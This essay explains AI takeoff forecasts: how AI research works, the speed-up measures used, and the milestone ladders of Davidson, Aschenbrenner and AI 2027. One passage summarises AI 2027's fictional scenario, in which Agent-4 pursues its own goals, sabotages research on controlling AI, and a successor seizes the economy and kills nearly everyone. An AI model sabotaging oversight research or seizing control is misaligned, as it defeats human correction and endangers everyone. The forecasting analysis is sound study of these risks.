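# Milestone ladders from superhuman coder to automated AI researcher in takeoff scenarios

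## How AI research is done, and what a capability ladder claims

Some forecasts describe AI progress as a ladder. AI first takes over the programming in AI research, then the whole research job, and then does research far better than any person could. Forecasters give each rung a number, the factor by which AI at that level speeds up the development of better AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the quantitative companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a median estimate of about a year, with wide error margins, between the lowest rung and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Whether such a short interval is believable depends a good deal on how AI companies do research today and which parts of the work AI speeds up.

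### From an idea to a training run

A researcher at a frontier AI company, one of the few that train the most capable models, might suspect that a language model would learn more from the same text if the harder material came last. The idea competes with dozens of others, so the researcher first has to decide whether it is worth testing, how small a model would be enough for the test, and what to compare it with. Someone then has to write the code, wait for a share of the company's chips, and watch the run for crashes and signs that it is unlikely to produce a useful result. The researcher then has to interpret the results, since an apparent gain may come from the new ordering or from a bug. If the gain looks real, the team repeats the test on progressively larger models, and the few ideas that keep working go into the company's next big model.

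Many of these loops run at once. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, each team does about one small training run a week and spends the days between on miniature runs to debug its code. The chips are seldom idle, because one team's experiment runs while another team writes code or studies its results. A team that writes code faster therefore joins the queue for chips sooner, but the number of chips stays the same.

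Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the work into experiment selection and experiment implementation. Selection covers having ideas, deciding which to test and drawing conclusions from the results; skill at it is called research taste. Implementation covers coding, running and monitoring experiments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, makes nearly the same distinction between the typical tasks of research scientists and research engineers, but notes that the two jobs overlap. The division is coarse, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, listed more than sixty tasks in six categories in its first taxonomy of the work.

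Forecasters generally expect AI to master implementation first. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) also rated engineering tasks as easier to automate than generating ideas. The usual reason given is that code is plentiful and easy to check. A program can be tested right away, but the worth of a research direction may take months to become clear, so developers have little to reward in training. Still, AI has shown some ability to choose between research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

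### Software, chips and effective compute

Companies improve AI models in two broad ways, by training them with more computing power ("training compute") and by finding better software, which here means algorithms, data, training methods and the tools around a model. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives GPT-3 as an example of more training compute, since it was essentially a scaled-up GPT-2. For software, it cites OpenAI's finding that the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system at constant performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

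Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company trains a model with ten times the computing power, using methods three times as efficient, effective compute rises thirtyfold, because the old methods would have needed thirty times the old computing power to produce an equally capable model. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, points out in a 2026 update that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses how to measure capability, and that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability looks increasingly doubtful.

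Experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses to test ideas, is a separate budget and probably a large one. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, they estimate 22.6% and 12.3%. The remainder also paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, so not all of it is experiment compute. Still, the figures fit poorly with Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which one big training run uses most of the chips.

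### Four speed-ups that are easy to confuse

Reports that AI is speeding up AI research often leave unclear what has sped up. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' coding. Labor uplift covers all the work of research staff, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines labor uplift as the factor X at which a company would be indifferent between having its technical staff work with AI assistance, as they do now, and having them do everything X times faster without it.

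Kokotajlo and Lifland define the AI R&D progress multiplier as the number of weeks of software progress without AI help that equal one week with it, while computing power stays fixed. Researchers in the no-AI case may still experiment on AI models but can't use them as assistants. The speed-up of overall AI progress also counts the gains from larger training runs.

When AI speeds up only coding, the overall labor uplift is smaller than the coding speedup. For example, if a hypothetical company's research staff spend half of a 40-hour week coding, and a new AI system makes only that half four times faster, the same work takes 25 hours, with 5 for coding and 20 for everything else. Labor uplift is therefore 40/25, or 1.6.

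The staff can now prepare 1.6 times as many experiments, but the company has no more chips than before, so they must run smaller experiments or wait. Redwood Research's rough formula raises the labor uplift of 1.6 to the power 0.55, which gives a software progress multiplier of about 1.3. If two thirds of the company's progress comes from software and a third from bigger training runs, and those runs grow no faster than before, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 1).

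| Quantity | What gets faster | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | Writing code | 4× |
| Labor uplift | All the work of research staff | 1.6× |
| AI R&D progress multiplier | Software progress, with computing power fixed | 1.3× |
| Overall speed-up | All AI progress, including larger training runs | 1.2× |

All of these constants are uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible, which would put the company's progress multiplier between 1.15 and 1.4. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current progress to training compute, while Redwood Research attributes a third.

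The step from 4 to 1.6 is also open to challenge, because it assumes that every project needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, cites evidence against this assumption. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If staff had spent half their time coding and the proportions were fixed, code output could at most have doubled, however fast the AI, because staff would still have had to do the other half of the work themselves. Kwa therefore lets staff use more code per project when code takes less time to produce. The simplest version of that model gives a labor uplift of √8, about 2.8, and with Redwood Research's exponent a progress multiplier of 1.77. The eightfold figure may overstate the gain, though. If AI writes twice as many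 lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the same formula gives a labor uplift of 2.

Confusing these quantities can change a forecast by years. In an internal survey in spring 2026, Anthropic employees reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain from the company's model Mythos Preview. Redwood Research calculates that if this were labor uplift, overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Its own low-confidence guess for labor uplift was 1.55, with 1.75 for research engineering alone. The employees may have meant only that the tasks they now do would take four times as long without AI. People give AI plenty of work they would never have done by hand, so that ratio can be high while research moves only modestly faster. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into a speed-up. "Four times the labor" is also ambiguous, because a company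 with four times as many employees gets much less done than one whose existing employees work four times as fast.

The numbers shrink at every step while AI helps mainly with implementation, but they do not have to. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at implementing them, in a company where implementation takes half of everyone's time. Nobody writes code any faster, but if the AI picks experiments that are each three times as valuable, software progress can more than double. This is why they give the largest multipliers on their ladder to the rungs where AI chooses the research.

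### When progress can feed on itself

A multiplier describes the pace of research at one level of AI capability. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on the returns to software research, which forecasters write as *r*. This is the number of times the value of AI research labor doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Better software can raise that value by letting more AI researchers run on the same chips or by making each one more capable.

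Eth and Davidson use a toy model in which all progress consists of papers. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. The easy discoveries are now gone, so the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that takes eighteen papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

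If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The intervals add up to eight months, at which point progress would in theory be infinite. In reality, physical limits would bring *r* down well before then. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where the required papers exactly double each time, as the workforce does, so each doubling takes the same two months. Above it, AI researchers multiply faster than discoveries get harder to find, and progress accelerates even if no chips are added.

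All this applies only once AI does the research, since better software does not double the number of human researchers. Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and AI capacity still grows about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. Forecasters disagree about whether *r* is above or below 1, partly because the toy model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

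### The ladder's claim, and two questions about remote work

A capability ladder claims that the abilities needed to automate AI research arrive as separate milestones, in a fixed order, and that each brings a speedup of a roughly predictable size. This is a stronger claim than that AI will speed up AI research. In *AI 2027* the milestones are a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence, with AI R&D progress multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. At a multiplier of 5, work that would take people four years without AI takes less than ten months. Each part of the claim could be wrong independently of the others. The milestones might not be separate, and Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already is, or nearly is, a superhuman researcher. The order might be wrong, or the multipliers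 much too high. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The report warns that new data may not resolve this disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

The ladder has no rung for ordinary office work, which many people have in mind when they imagine powerful AI. A drop-in remote worker, meaning an AI that could take over a remote employee's accounts and tasks without any redesign of the job, might arrive before the superhuman coder or only after AI has automated its own research. Eth and Davidson come close to assuming that frontier AI research can be done entirely through a screen when they describe full automation as AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at the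 leading companies. Reading results, writing code and starting a run all happen at a keyboard, but Toner and colleagues point out that an AI company also has to raise money, hire people, buy or rent its chips and keep them running.

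## Before 2025: the automated researcher and the drop-in remote worker

The idea behind the ladder is about sixty years old and began with a single milestone. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He declined to guess how the later machines would work. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, dates much the same argument by Good to 1959.

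Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms people at everything. It doesn't cover a machine that can do only half of a designer's job, or all of that job but no other. Forecasters who wanted dates had to define these intermediate stages.

### Automation as a percentage

Tom Davidson made the most detailed early attempt in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Its milestones are percentages of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from 20% to 100%. "Readily" meant that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. The full *Takeoff speeds report* already used remote work in its definition of a cognitive task, which is any part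 of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. That includes a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe, but not the purely physical part of fixing it.

Automating research tasks speeds up research, which produces better AI, which takes over more tasks. Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human work, and output doubles as long as the AIs keep pace on their own half. The AIs will soon far outnumber the people they replaced, which raises output further, up to a limit that depends on how much the human tasks hold up the rest. In general, automating a fraction *x* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, by at most the cube of that. Automating a fifth of the tasks gives a factor between 1.25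 and about 2, half gives 2 to 8, and three quarters gives 4 to 64.

Davidson derived these figures for the whole economy and applied the same logic to research, where increasingly difficult discoveries and limited compute for experiments would slow progress. He also assumed that research tasks would be somewhat easier to automate than others, so that when AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it might already be able to do 40% of those in research.

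In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI that could do all tasks required 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20% of them. Closing that gap took about twelve years in the model with human investment alone, and about five with AI helping. Ten thousand runs with varied inputs gave a median of about three years. Davidson's final estimate was also about three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years. The median date for full automation was 2043.

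Davidson's projections beyond that point matter more for the later ladders. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year with human researchers. AI that could do every cognitive task would multiply the labor going into software research by more than ten, so he expected the first doubling after full automation to take a month or less. He gave about a 65% chance to a temporary "software-only singularity", in which *r* starts above 1 and software progress accelerates on a roughly fixed stock of chips. This might not happen if the remaining gains had become too hard to find, or if progress had to wait for expensive experiments and training runs lasting months. Even then, he expected that developers could reach superintelligence within a year, partly because AI would also be speeding up chip design and production.

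Kokotajlo, Lifland and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave Davidson feedback on the report two years before *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner later wrote a much shorter account of the same process.

### The drop-in remote worker

Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, on June 4, 2024, after OpenAI fired him that April. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, an article in The New Atlantis, so he had a financial stake in being right.

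The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, begins by extrapolating past trends. Aschenbrenner estimated that between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by a factor of 30,000 to a million, and the models went from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. His best guess was that effective compute would grow by another factor of 100,000 by the end of 2027, bringing another jump in ability of about the same size.

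Aschenbrenner argued that a smarter GPT-4 would still be a chatbot, and that turning it into a colleague would take "unhobbling", his word for removing the simple obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. One obstacle was that GPT-4 lacked context, like a smart new hire five minutes into the job who hasn't read the company's documents or code. Models that could take in much more text at once might solve this. Another was that GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equated to a few minutes of human thought, while a project that takes a person months would need millions. It also couldn't use a computer the way people do, by joining video calls, sending emails and working in the company's software.

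With these obstacles gone, he expected "something that looks a lot like a drop-in remote worker". A company would onboard this AI like any new employee. The AI would message colleagues, submit code for review, and spend weeks completing a large project on its own.

"Drop-in" referred to ease of adoption as well as ability. Companies have to redesign their workflows to benefit from weaker AI, but an AI that fits an existing job requires very little redesign. Aschenbrenner thought companies might take so long to adapt to weaker AI that the drop-in worker would arrive before they had finished, in which case much of the economic effect would come suddenly. The drop-in standard was more demanding than Davidson's, which allowed up to a year of engineering for each task.

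### Two definitions of the same year

Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and, within a few paragraphs, described it both as AI that could automate basically every cognitive job that people can do remotely and as AI that could "fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". The first description is broader if AI research is one remote job among many. An AI might run research projects very well and still be very bad at negotiating a lease over video. Kannegieter's August 2024 critique, *AI Timelines and National Security*, used only the broader sense, AI that automates complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

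Aschenbrenner saw a gap between the automated researcher and the drop-in remote worker, but he expected it to close quickly. Once AI could automate AI research, the automated researchers would solve the remaining problems in automating everything else, so on that view there was little point in dating the two milestones separately. He put wide error bars on their shared date because training data might run out, or unhobbling might stall and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

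The second essay, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, opens with Good's passage on the intelligence explosion and explains why AI researchers' jobs could be among the first to be automated. Researchers at the leading labs can work entirely on computers, so AI would need neither robots nor a biology lab to do the same. Aschenbrenner also considers the job fairly straightforward, a repeating loop of questions and experiments. The people who train AI models know this job better than any other, and their companies have a strong incentive to automate it. Finally, some of the field's biggest advances look almost trivial in hindsight, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are now standard in large neural networks.

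That last example is weaker evidence than it looks. Adding an input to an output takes about one line of code. The hard part was thinking of the change and testing it ahead of countless other one-line changes that do nothing. If most advances are like this, AI research may not require much technical complexity, but a lot of its value lies in research taste, which is probably the harder part to automate.

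### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner estimated how many copies of an AI a company could run by 2027. He assumed tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about a dollar an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo's output, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of almost 200 million people, or about 100 million if the company kept half the chips for experiments. A leading lab had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. Alternatively, the company could run about a million copies at a hundred times human speed.

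He estimated that a million times the labor would make research only ten times faster, because all the copies would share the same limited compute for experiments. He called this the most important bottleneck. Algorithmic efficiency was improving about threefold a year, which compounds to roughly 100,000-fold over a decade. At ten times the pace, those gains would take one year.

Aschenbrenner's support for the factor of ten was mostly informal. He noted that some researchers already make ten times as much progress as others with the same computing power. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that most projects could get by on a third to a tenth of the compute if researchers avoided silly bugs, got each experiment right the first time and ran only the most informative ones. The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that tens of thousands of academics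 work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them had been working on the wrong problems and didn't know the labs' unpublished methods, which is plausible but doesn't show that compute was unimportant.

He also had to argue that the burst would last as discoveries got harder. By his rough estimate, algorithms had improved a hundredfold in four years while a leading lab's research staff had grown perhaps tenfold, which implies an *r* of about 2, well above the threshold for accelerating progress. But his estimate attributes all the gains to the researchers. On his own trend line, training compute also grew about a hundredfold in four years, and experiment compute presumably grew as well. If extra experiments produced some of the gains, the true *r* was lower.

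### An engineer first, then a researcher

Aschenbrenner's discussion of bottlenecks also contains a more gradual version of the story. He accepted the economists' point that automating 70% of a job soon turns the other 30% into the bottleneck, and he thought the last tenth of an AI researcher's job might be especially hard to automate. He expected AI's abilities to be uneven, so that it might code better than the best engineers and still have blind spots elsewhere. That could stretch the process into stages:

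| Period | Stage in Aschenbrenner's slower version | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | Nearly automated engineer, with blind spots in other areas | Work 1.5–2× as fast |
| 2027/28 | Nearly automated researchers, able to automate more than 90% | Progress at least 3× as fast |
| 2028/29 | Full automation, leading to superintelligence | Progress at least 10× as fast |

This is close to a capability ladder, with the engineer before the researcher and a number for each. But Aschenbrenner did not show how he derived the first two numbers, and the table mixes two quantities: the first row is about work and the others are about progress. With the exponent that Redwood Research proposed in 2026, staff who work 1.5 to 2 times as fast make software progress only about 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast. Aschenbrenner also did not say what an AI would have to do to count as a nearly automated engineer.

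Davidson's model has nearly the opposite weakness. It gives a speed-up for every level of automation but doesn't tie the levels to particular skills. Two tasks that earn people the same total pay count equally, even if one is fixing bugs and the other is deciding what the lab should study next. Davidson acknowledged that the percentage of tasks automated would be hard to measure. It was also easy to misread. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's June 2023 explainer, describes the milestones as AI that can do 20% and then 100% of human *jobs*, although AI that can do a fifth of everyone's tasks might not be able to do all of any one job.

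So neither account would have let an AI company work out which stage it had reached or how much faster its research should be going as a result. *AI 2027* addressed both problems in April 2025 by making the coder and the researcher separate milestones, each with its own test and its own multiplier for research speed.

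## April 2025: the four milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI company, month by month from mid-2025. Its AI agents start out expensive and unreliable, but by the end of 2027 they are far better than people at every kind of mental work. The story describes each milestone in about a line, and the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published alongside it gives the full tests.

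### What each milestone requires

A superhuman coder (SC) does the coding in AI research at least as well as the company's best coder. This coding includes implementing experiments but not deciding which ones to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland also require that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best coder.

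Speed here means the time it takes to finish a task, so an agent that writes code at a hundred times human speed could still fail the test if it has to redo most of it. Time spent waiting for experiments doesn't count. One "agent" may be several copies of the model working together, for instance making many attempts and keeping the best. The agents also need enough range to match other top coders with different specialties. The 5% is roughly the share of computing power that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect companies to spend on AI research labor by then. They measure the 30 times against the staff they would expect the company to have without automation, because otherwise a company could get closer to the milestone by firing people.

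The SC milestone lies some way beyond the full automation of coding. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers has an AI that matches its best coder on every task. If the AI is only ten times as fast, or if 5% of the company's chips can run only 5,000 agents, it is not yet an SC, even though it could already replace every programmer on the staff. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland restated the test as whether the company would be indifferent between having the SC and having 30 copies of each of its human coders, all working 30 times as fast. The host had first understood the SC as an AI that needs those advantages just to equal the existing staff.

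A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions as a superhuman coder (SC), but for the best researcher's whole job, including research taste. Coding is part of that job, so an SC can't arrive after an SAR, though the same system could be the first to reach both milestones.

The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is as fast and as numerous as the SAR but much better at research than any person. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "much better" by the spread of ability inside the company. The gap between SAR and SIAR is twice the gap between an automated median researcher and SAR. They measure these gaps on a log scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, because it fits the way ability varies among researchers. If the best researcher's work is worth 4 times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work is worth 4 × 4 = 16 times the best researcher's. On an ordinary scale, the best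 researcher would be 3 units above the median and the SIAR another 6 units above that, making it only 2.5 times as good as the best researcher.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to pass a similar test on every cognitive task, exceeding the best human professional by twice as much as the best exceeds the median one. The median professional is probably weaker than the median employee of a leading AI company, so the gap between best and median is wider here.

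### From Agent-1 to superintelligence

In early 2026, OpenBrain uses Agent-1 for AI research and makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, a multiplier of 1.5. By January 2027, the latest Agent-1 can double the pace and a new model, Agent-2, can triple it. Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist. People still choose the projects, and each researcher manages a team of AIs. In February, China steals Agent-2. After that, the Chinese project is never more than a few months behind, which OpenBrain's leaders later use as a reason not to slow down.

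In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-3 is the superhuman coder, reached in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which Kokotajlo and colleagues equate to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working 30 times as fast. Those 50,000 coders are about 30 times the research staff they project for the company, as the definition requires. The numbers are rough. According to a footnote in the PDF edition, each coder takes about eight copies of the model, which would make only 25,000 coders. By this point, algorithmic progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI.

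With coding automated, OpenBrain works on Agent-3's weak points. It gives a thousand copies a few hundred chips and some research problems, and scores them on how impressive their results are. By June the multiplier is 10. Most human staff can no longer contribute usefully, but the best researchers are still better at research taste and planning, and research would go half as fast without people. In July the company releases a cheaper version that is useful for remote jobs. The multiplier reaches 25 in August. Agent-4 follows in September, and a single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, but progress is only about 50 times as fast because the copies have too few chips for their experiments.

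Agent-4 also has goals of its own, and OpenBrain finds signs that it is sabotaging research into keeping AI under control. In one of the story's two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5. The AI Futures Project describes Agent-5's lead over the best human researcher as twice that person's lead over an ordinary OpenBrain researcher, which is essentially the SIAR definition. Agent-5 and its successor take control of the economy, and in 2030 AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, OpenBrain switches to AI whose reasoning people can monitor, and a small committee stays in charge.

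The table compares the story with the takeoff forecast. The story's last two multipliers come from a timeline on the AI Futures Project's summary page.

| Milestone | Date in story | Median date in forecast (80% interval) | Multiplier in story | Multiplier in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 | 5 |
| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 25 |
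| SIAR | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 250 |
| ASI | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | 2,000 |

AI 2027's story goes from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in nine months, while the takeoff forecast's median is thirteen. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting the forecast after they had settled the story's dates, and Lifland said on AXRP that moving those dates would have meant a lot of rewriting. The forecast helped space the milestones, but otherwise it mainly explains the reasoning behind them. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster. December 2027 also looks early for ASI by the story's own account. ASI by definition leaves no people who are still better than the AI at niche skills, but a footnote to the mid-2028 passage in the AI Futures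 Project's PDF allows for a short period in which some people are still better than Agent-5 at such skills.

### The assumed starting date

The takeoff forecast assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027. Lifland and his coauthors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, and Lifland's was 2030. In July 2025 they moved the forecast's median a year and a half later.

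The date rested on a separate timelines forecast, which extrapolated METR's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Nobody knew which time horizon would make an AI a superhuman coder, and two of the forecasters chose values as far apart as six weeks and ten years. The choice hardly matters on one of the forecast's main curves, where each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, so the time horizon passes any threshold in under four years, whether AI starts at fifteen minutes or at one second.

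Lifland's defense on AXRP was that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon has to become infinite at some point. But he called the 10% a crude choice and said that forecasts of this kind still depend heavily on intuition. He also acknowledged that the timelines model mistakenly treated AI that doubles the speed of research as if it doubled the rate of software progress from then on. This ignored that discoveries get harder to find, and it made the SC date too early.

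### Turning human years into calendar months

The takeoff forecast avoids that mistake by starting from a thought experiment in which OpenBrain has just built a superhuman coder (SC) but its researchers may not use it. OpenBrain gets no more researchers or chips, and it may not train anything with more computing power than the SC took. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years, *H*, the researchers would need to reach the next milestone, then use the multiplier to shorten that time. The comparison is fair because the researchers face the same hard remaining problems as the AI would. Lifland considers *H* the weakest part of the method because it is hard to know how to ask people about it. Some of the estimates came from Kokotajlo's ideas about what the next step would take, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

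The multiplier rises as the gap closes. If it grows exponentially from *a* at one milestone to *b* at the next, the calendar time is

(*H*/*a*) × (1 − *a*/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first factor, *H*/*a*, is the time the gap would take if the AI never improved along the way. From SC to SAR, *H* is 4 years and the multiplier goes from 5 to 25. Without improvement that would take 4/5, or 0.8 years, and the rising multiplier cuts it to about 0.4.

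| Gap | Human-only years (*H*) | Multiplier | Calendar years by the formula | Published median | With every multiplier halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

The first row doesn't quite match because Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first SC is already an SAR, or very nearly one. With 15 of every 100 simulation runs at zero, the median run has an *H* of about 3.4 years instead of 4, which takes 0.34 calendar years.

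Altogether, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. Halving every multiplier stretches this to about twenty months. The early multipliers matter most. Halving only SC's, from 5 to 2.5, adds about twelve weeks, while halving only ASI's adds about two and a half weeks. The published intervals don't reflect errors in the multipliers, because the simulation varied only the human-only times and kept the multipliers fixed. It also left out growth in the supply of chips, which would shorten the gaps between milestones.

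The published medians for the three gaps add up to 0.76 years, which would put ASI in December 2027, as in the story. The forecast's median is later, April 2028, because medians of very lopsided distributions don't add up. A run with one very long gap ends late, however short the other two are.

### What a coder might lack

The four years between SC and SAR are a blend of three cases.

In the first scenario, which has a 15% probability, there is no gap between the superhuman coder and the AI researcher. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and the skills that make a great coder might carry over to research. Great engineers and great scientists may have much the same way of planning a project or noticing that they are stuck, and differ mainly in what they know.

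In the second case (55% likely), the SC lacks skills that its training never covered. OpenBrain would have to build new training environments, which are practice tasks with a way to score the results. An AI might manage a team of SCs trying to replicate a paper, predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or pick out the most promising breakthroughs of the past six months without having seen any data from that period. Kokotajlo and Lifland split this case in two. If the new training needs no more computing power than the SC's did (25%), people would take about two years. If it needs much more (30%), they would first have to make training more efficient, and the estimate is about five years. In the story, Agent-3's practice on research problems is an example of this case.

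Research is harder to score than code because it takes longer to judge. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that some coding skills are also hard to score, such as writing secure code that does what the project's lead scientist intended, and that the methods that worked for those skills might also work for research.

If it doesn't, the third case applies (30% probability), and the gap is a scientific problem. Research might require learning from far fewer examples than coding does, and existing methods might not be capable of that. Kokotajlo and Lifland again estimate about five years, with an 80% interval from two to fifteen. They expect years rather than decades because game-playing AI took less than a decade to get from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a system that learns from very little data. This is a single favorable example, from a field where the score is always known.

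The estimates also depend on the assumed starting date. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that most barriers that could prevent an SAR in 2027 would also have prevented an SC that year, so an early SC is evidence that few barriers are left. Lifland made the same point on AXRP, arguing that if coding automation comes soon, capability must require little computing power and algorithmic progress, and the later steps probably require little too. The four years therefore shouldn't be applied unchanged if the SC arrives in, say, 2032.

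### Why the later intervals are so wide

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the gap from SAR to SIAR by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the value of AI labor by the same factor. The SIAR gap is by definition twice the gap from median researcher to SAR, so it takes twice as many doublings. They put the effort behind an automated median researcher at about 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and guess that people would need 5 more years to reach SAR, which multiplies the total by 1.5. Reaching SIAR means multiplying by 1.5 twice more, which brings the total from 15 years to about 34. The increase is the 19 years shown in the table.

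An error in the 5-year guess therefore compounds. The guess has an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. Using 1 year gives a SIAR gap of 2.3 years, and using 25 gives nearly 400, which is why the published interval around 19 years runs from 2.3 to 380. In calendar time, the lower end is about two weeks. The published upper end is 56 years, probably a misprint for 5.6, since 380 human years take about six calendar years at these multipliers.

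From SIAR to ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect about one and a half more jumps of the same size, with an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. That gives a median of 95 years of human research and an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million years. They say the upper end is probably too high. Still, a million years of human research would take centuries even at a multiplier of 2,000, so the forecast leaves a real possibility that AI research is fully automated but ASI doesn't arrive this century.

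They calculate that the 5-year guess also implies a value of about 4 for *r*, the returns to software research, which is higher than Davidson's best guesses of 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently. If people needed 10 years instead of 5, *r* would be about 2.3, and the SIAR gap would be 60 human years and nearly one calendar year. With an *r* of 1.2, the same arithmetic gives more than 500 human years and about eight calendar years.

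Kokotajlo and Lifland defend the higher value by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results. They say this misses abilities that old algorithms might never have reached with any amount of computing power, just as Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for this, but they think that is too little. They may be right, but they acknowledge that such improvements are harder to measure, so the disagreement rests mostly on intuition.

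### Longer estimates and objections

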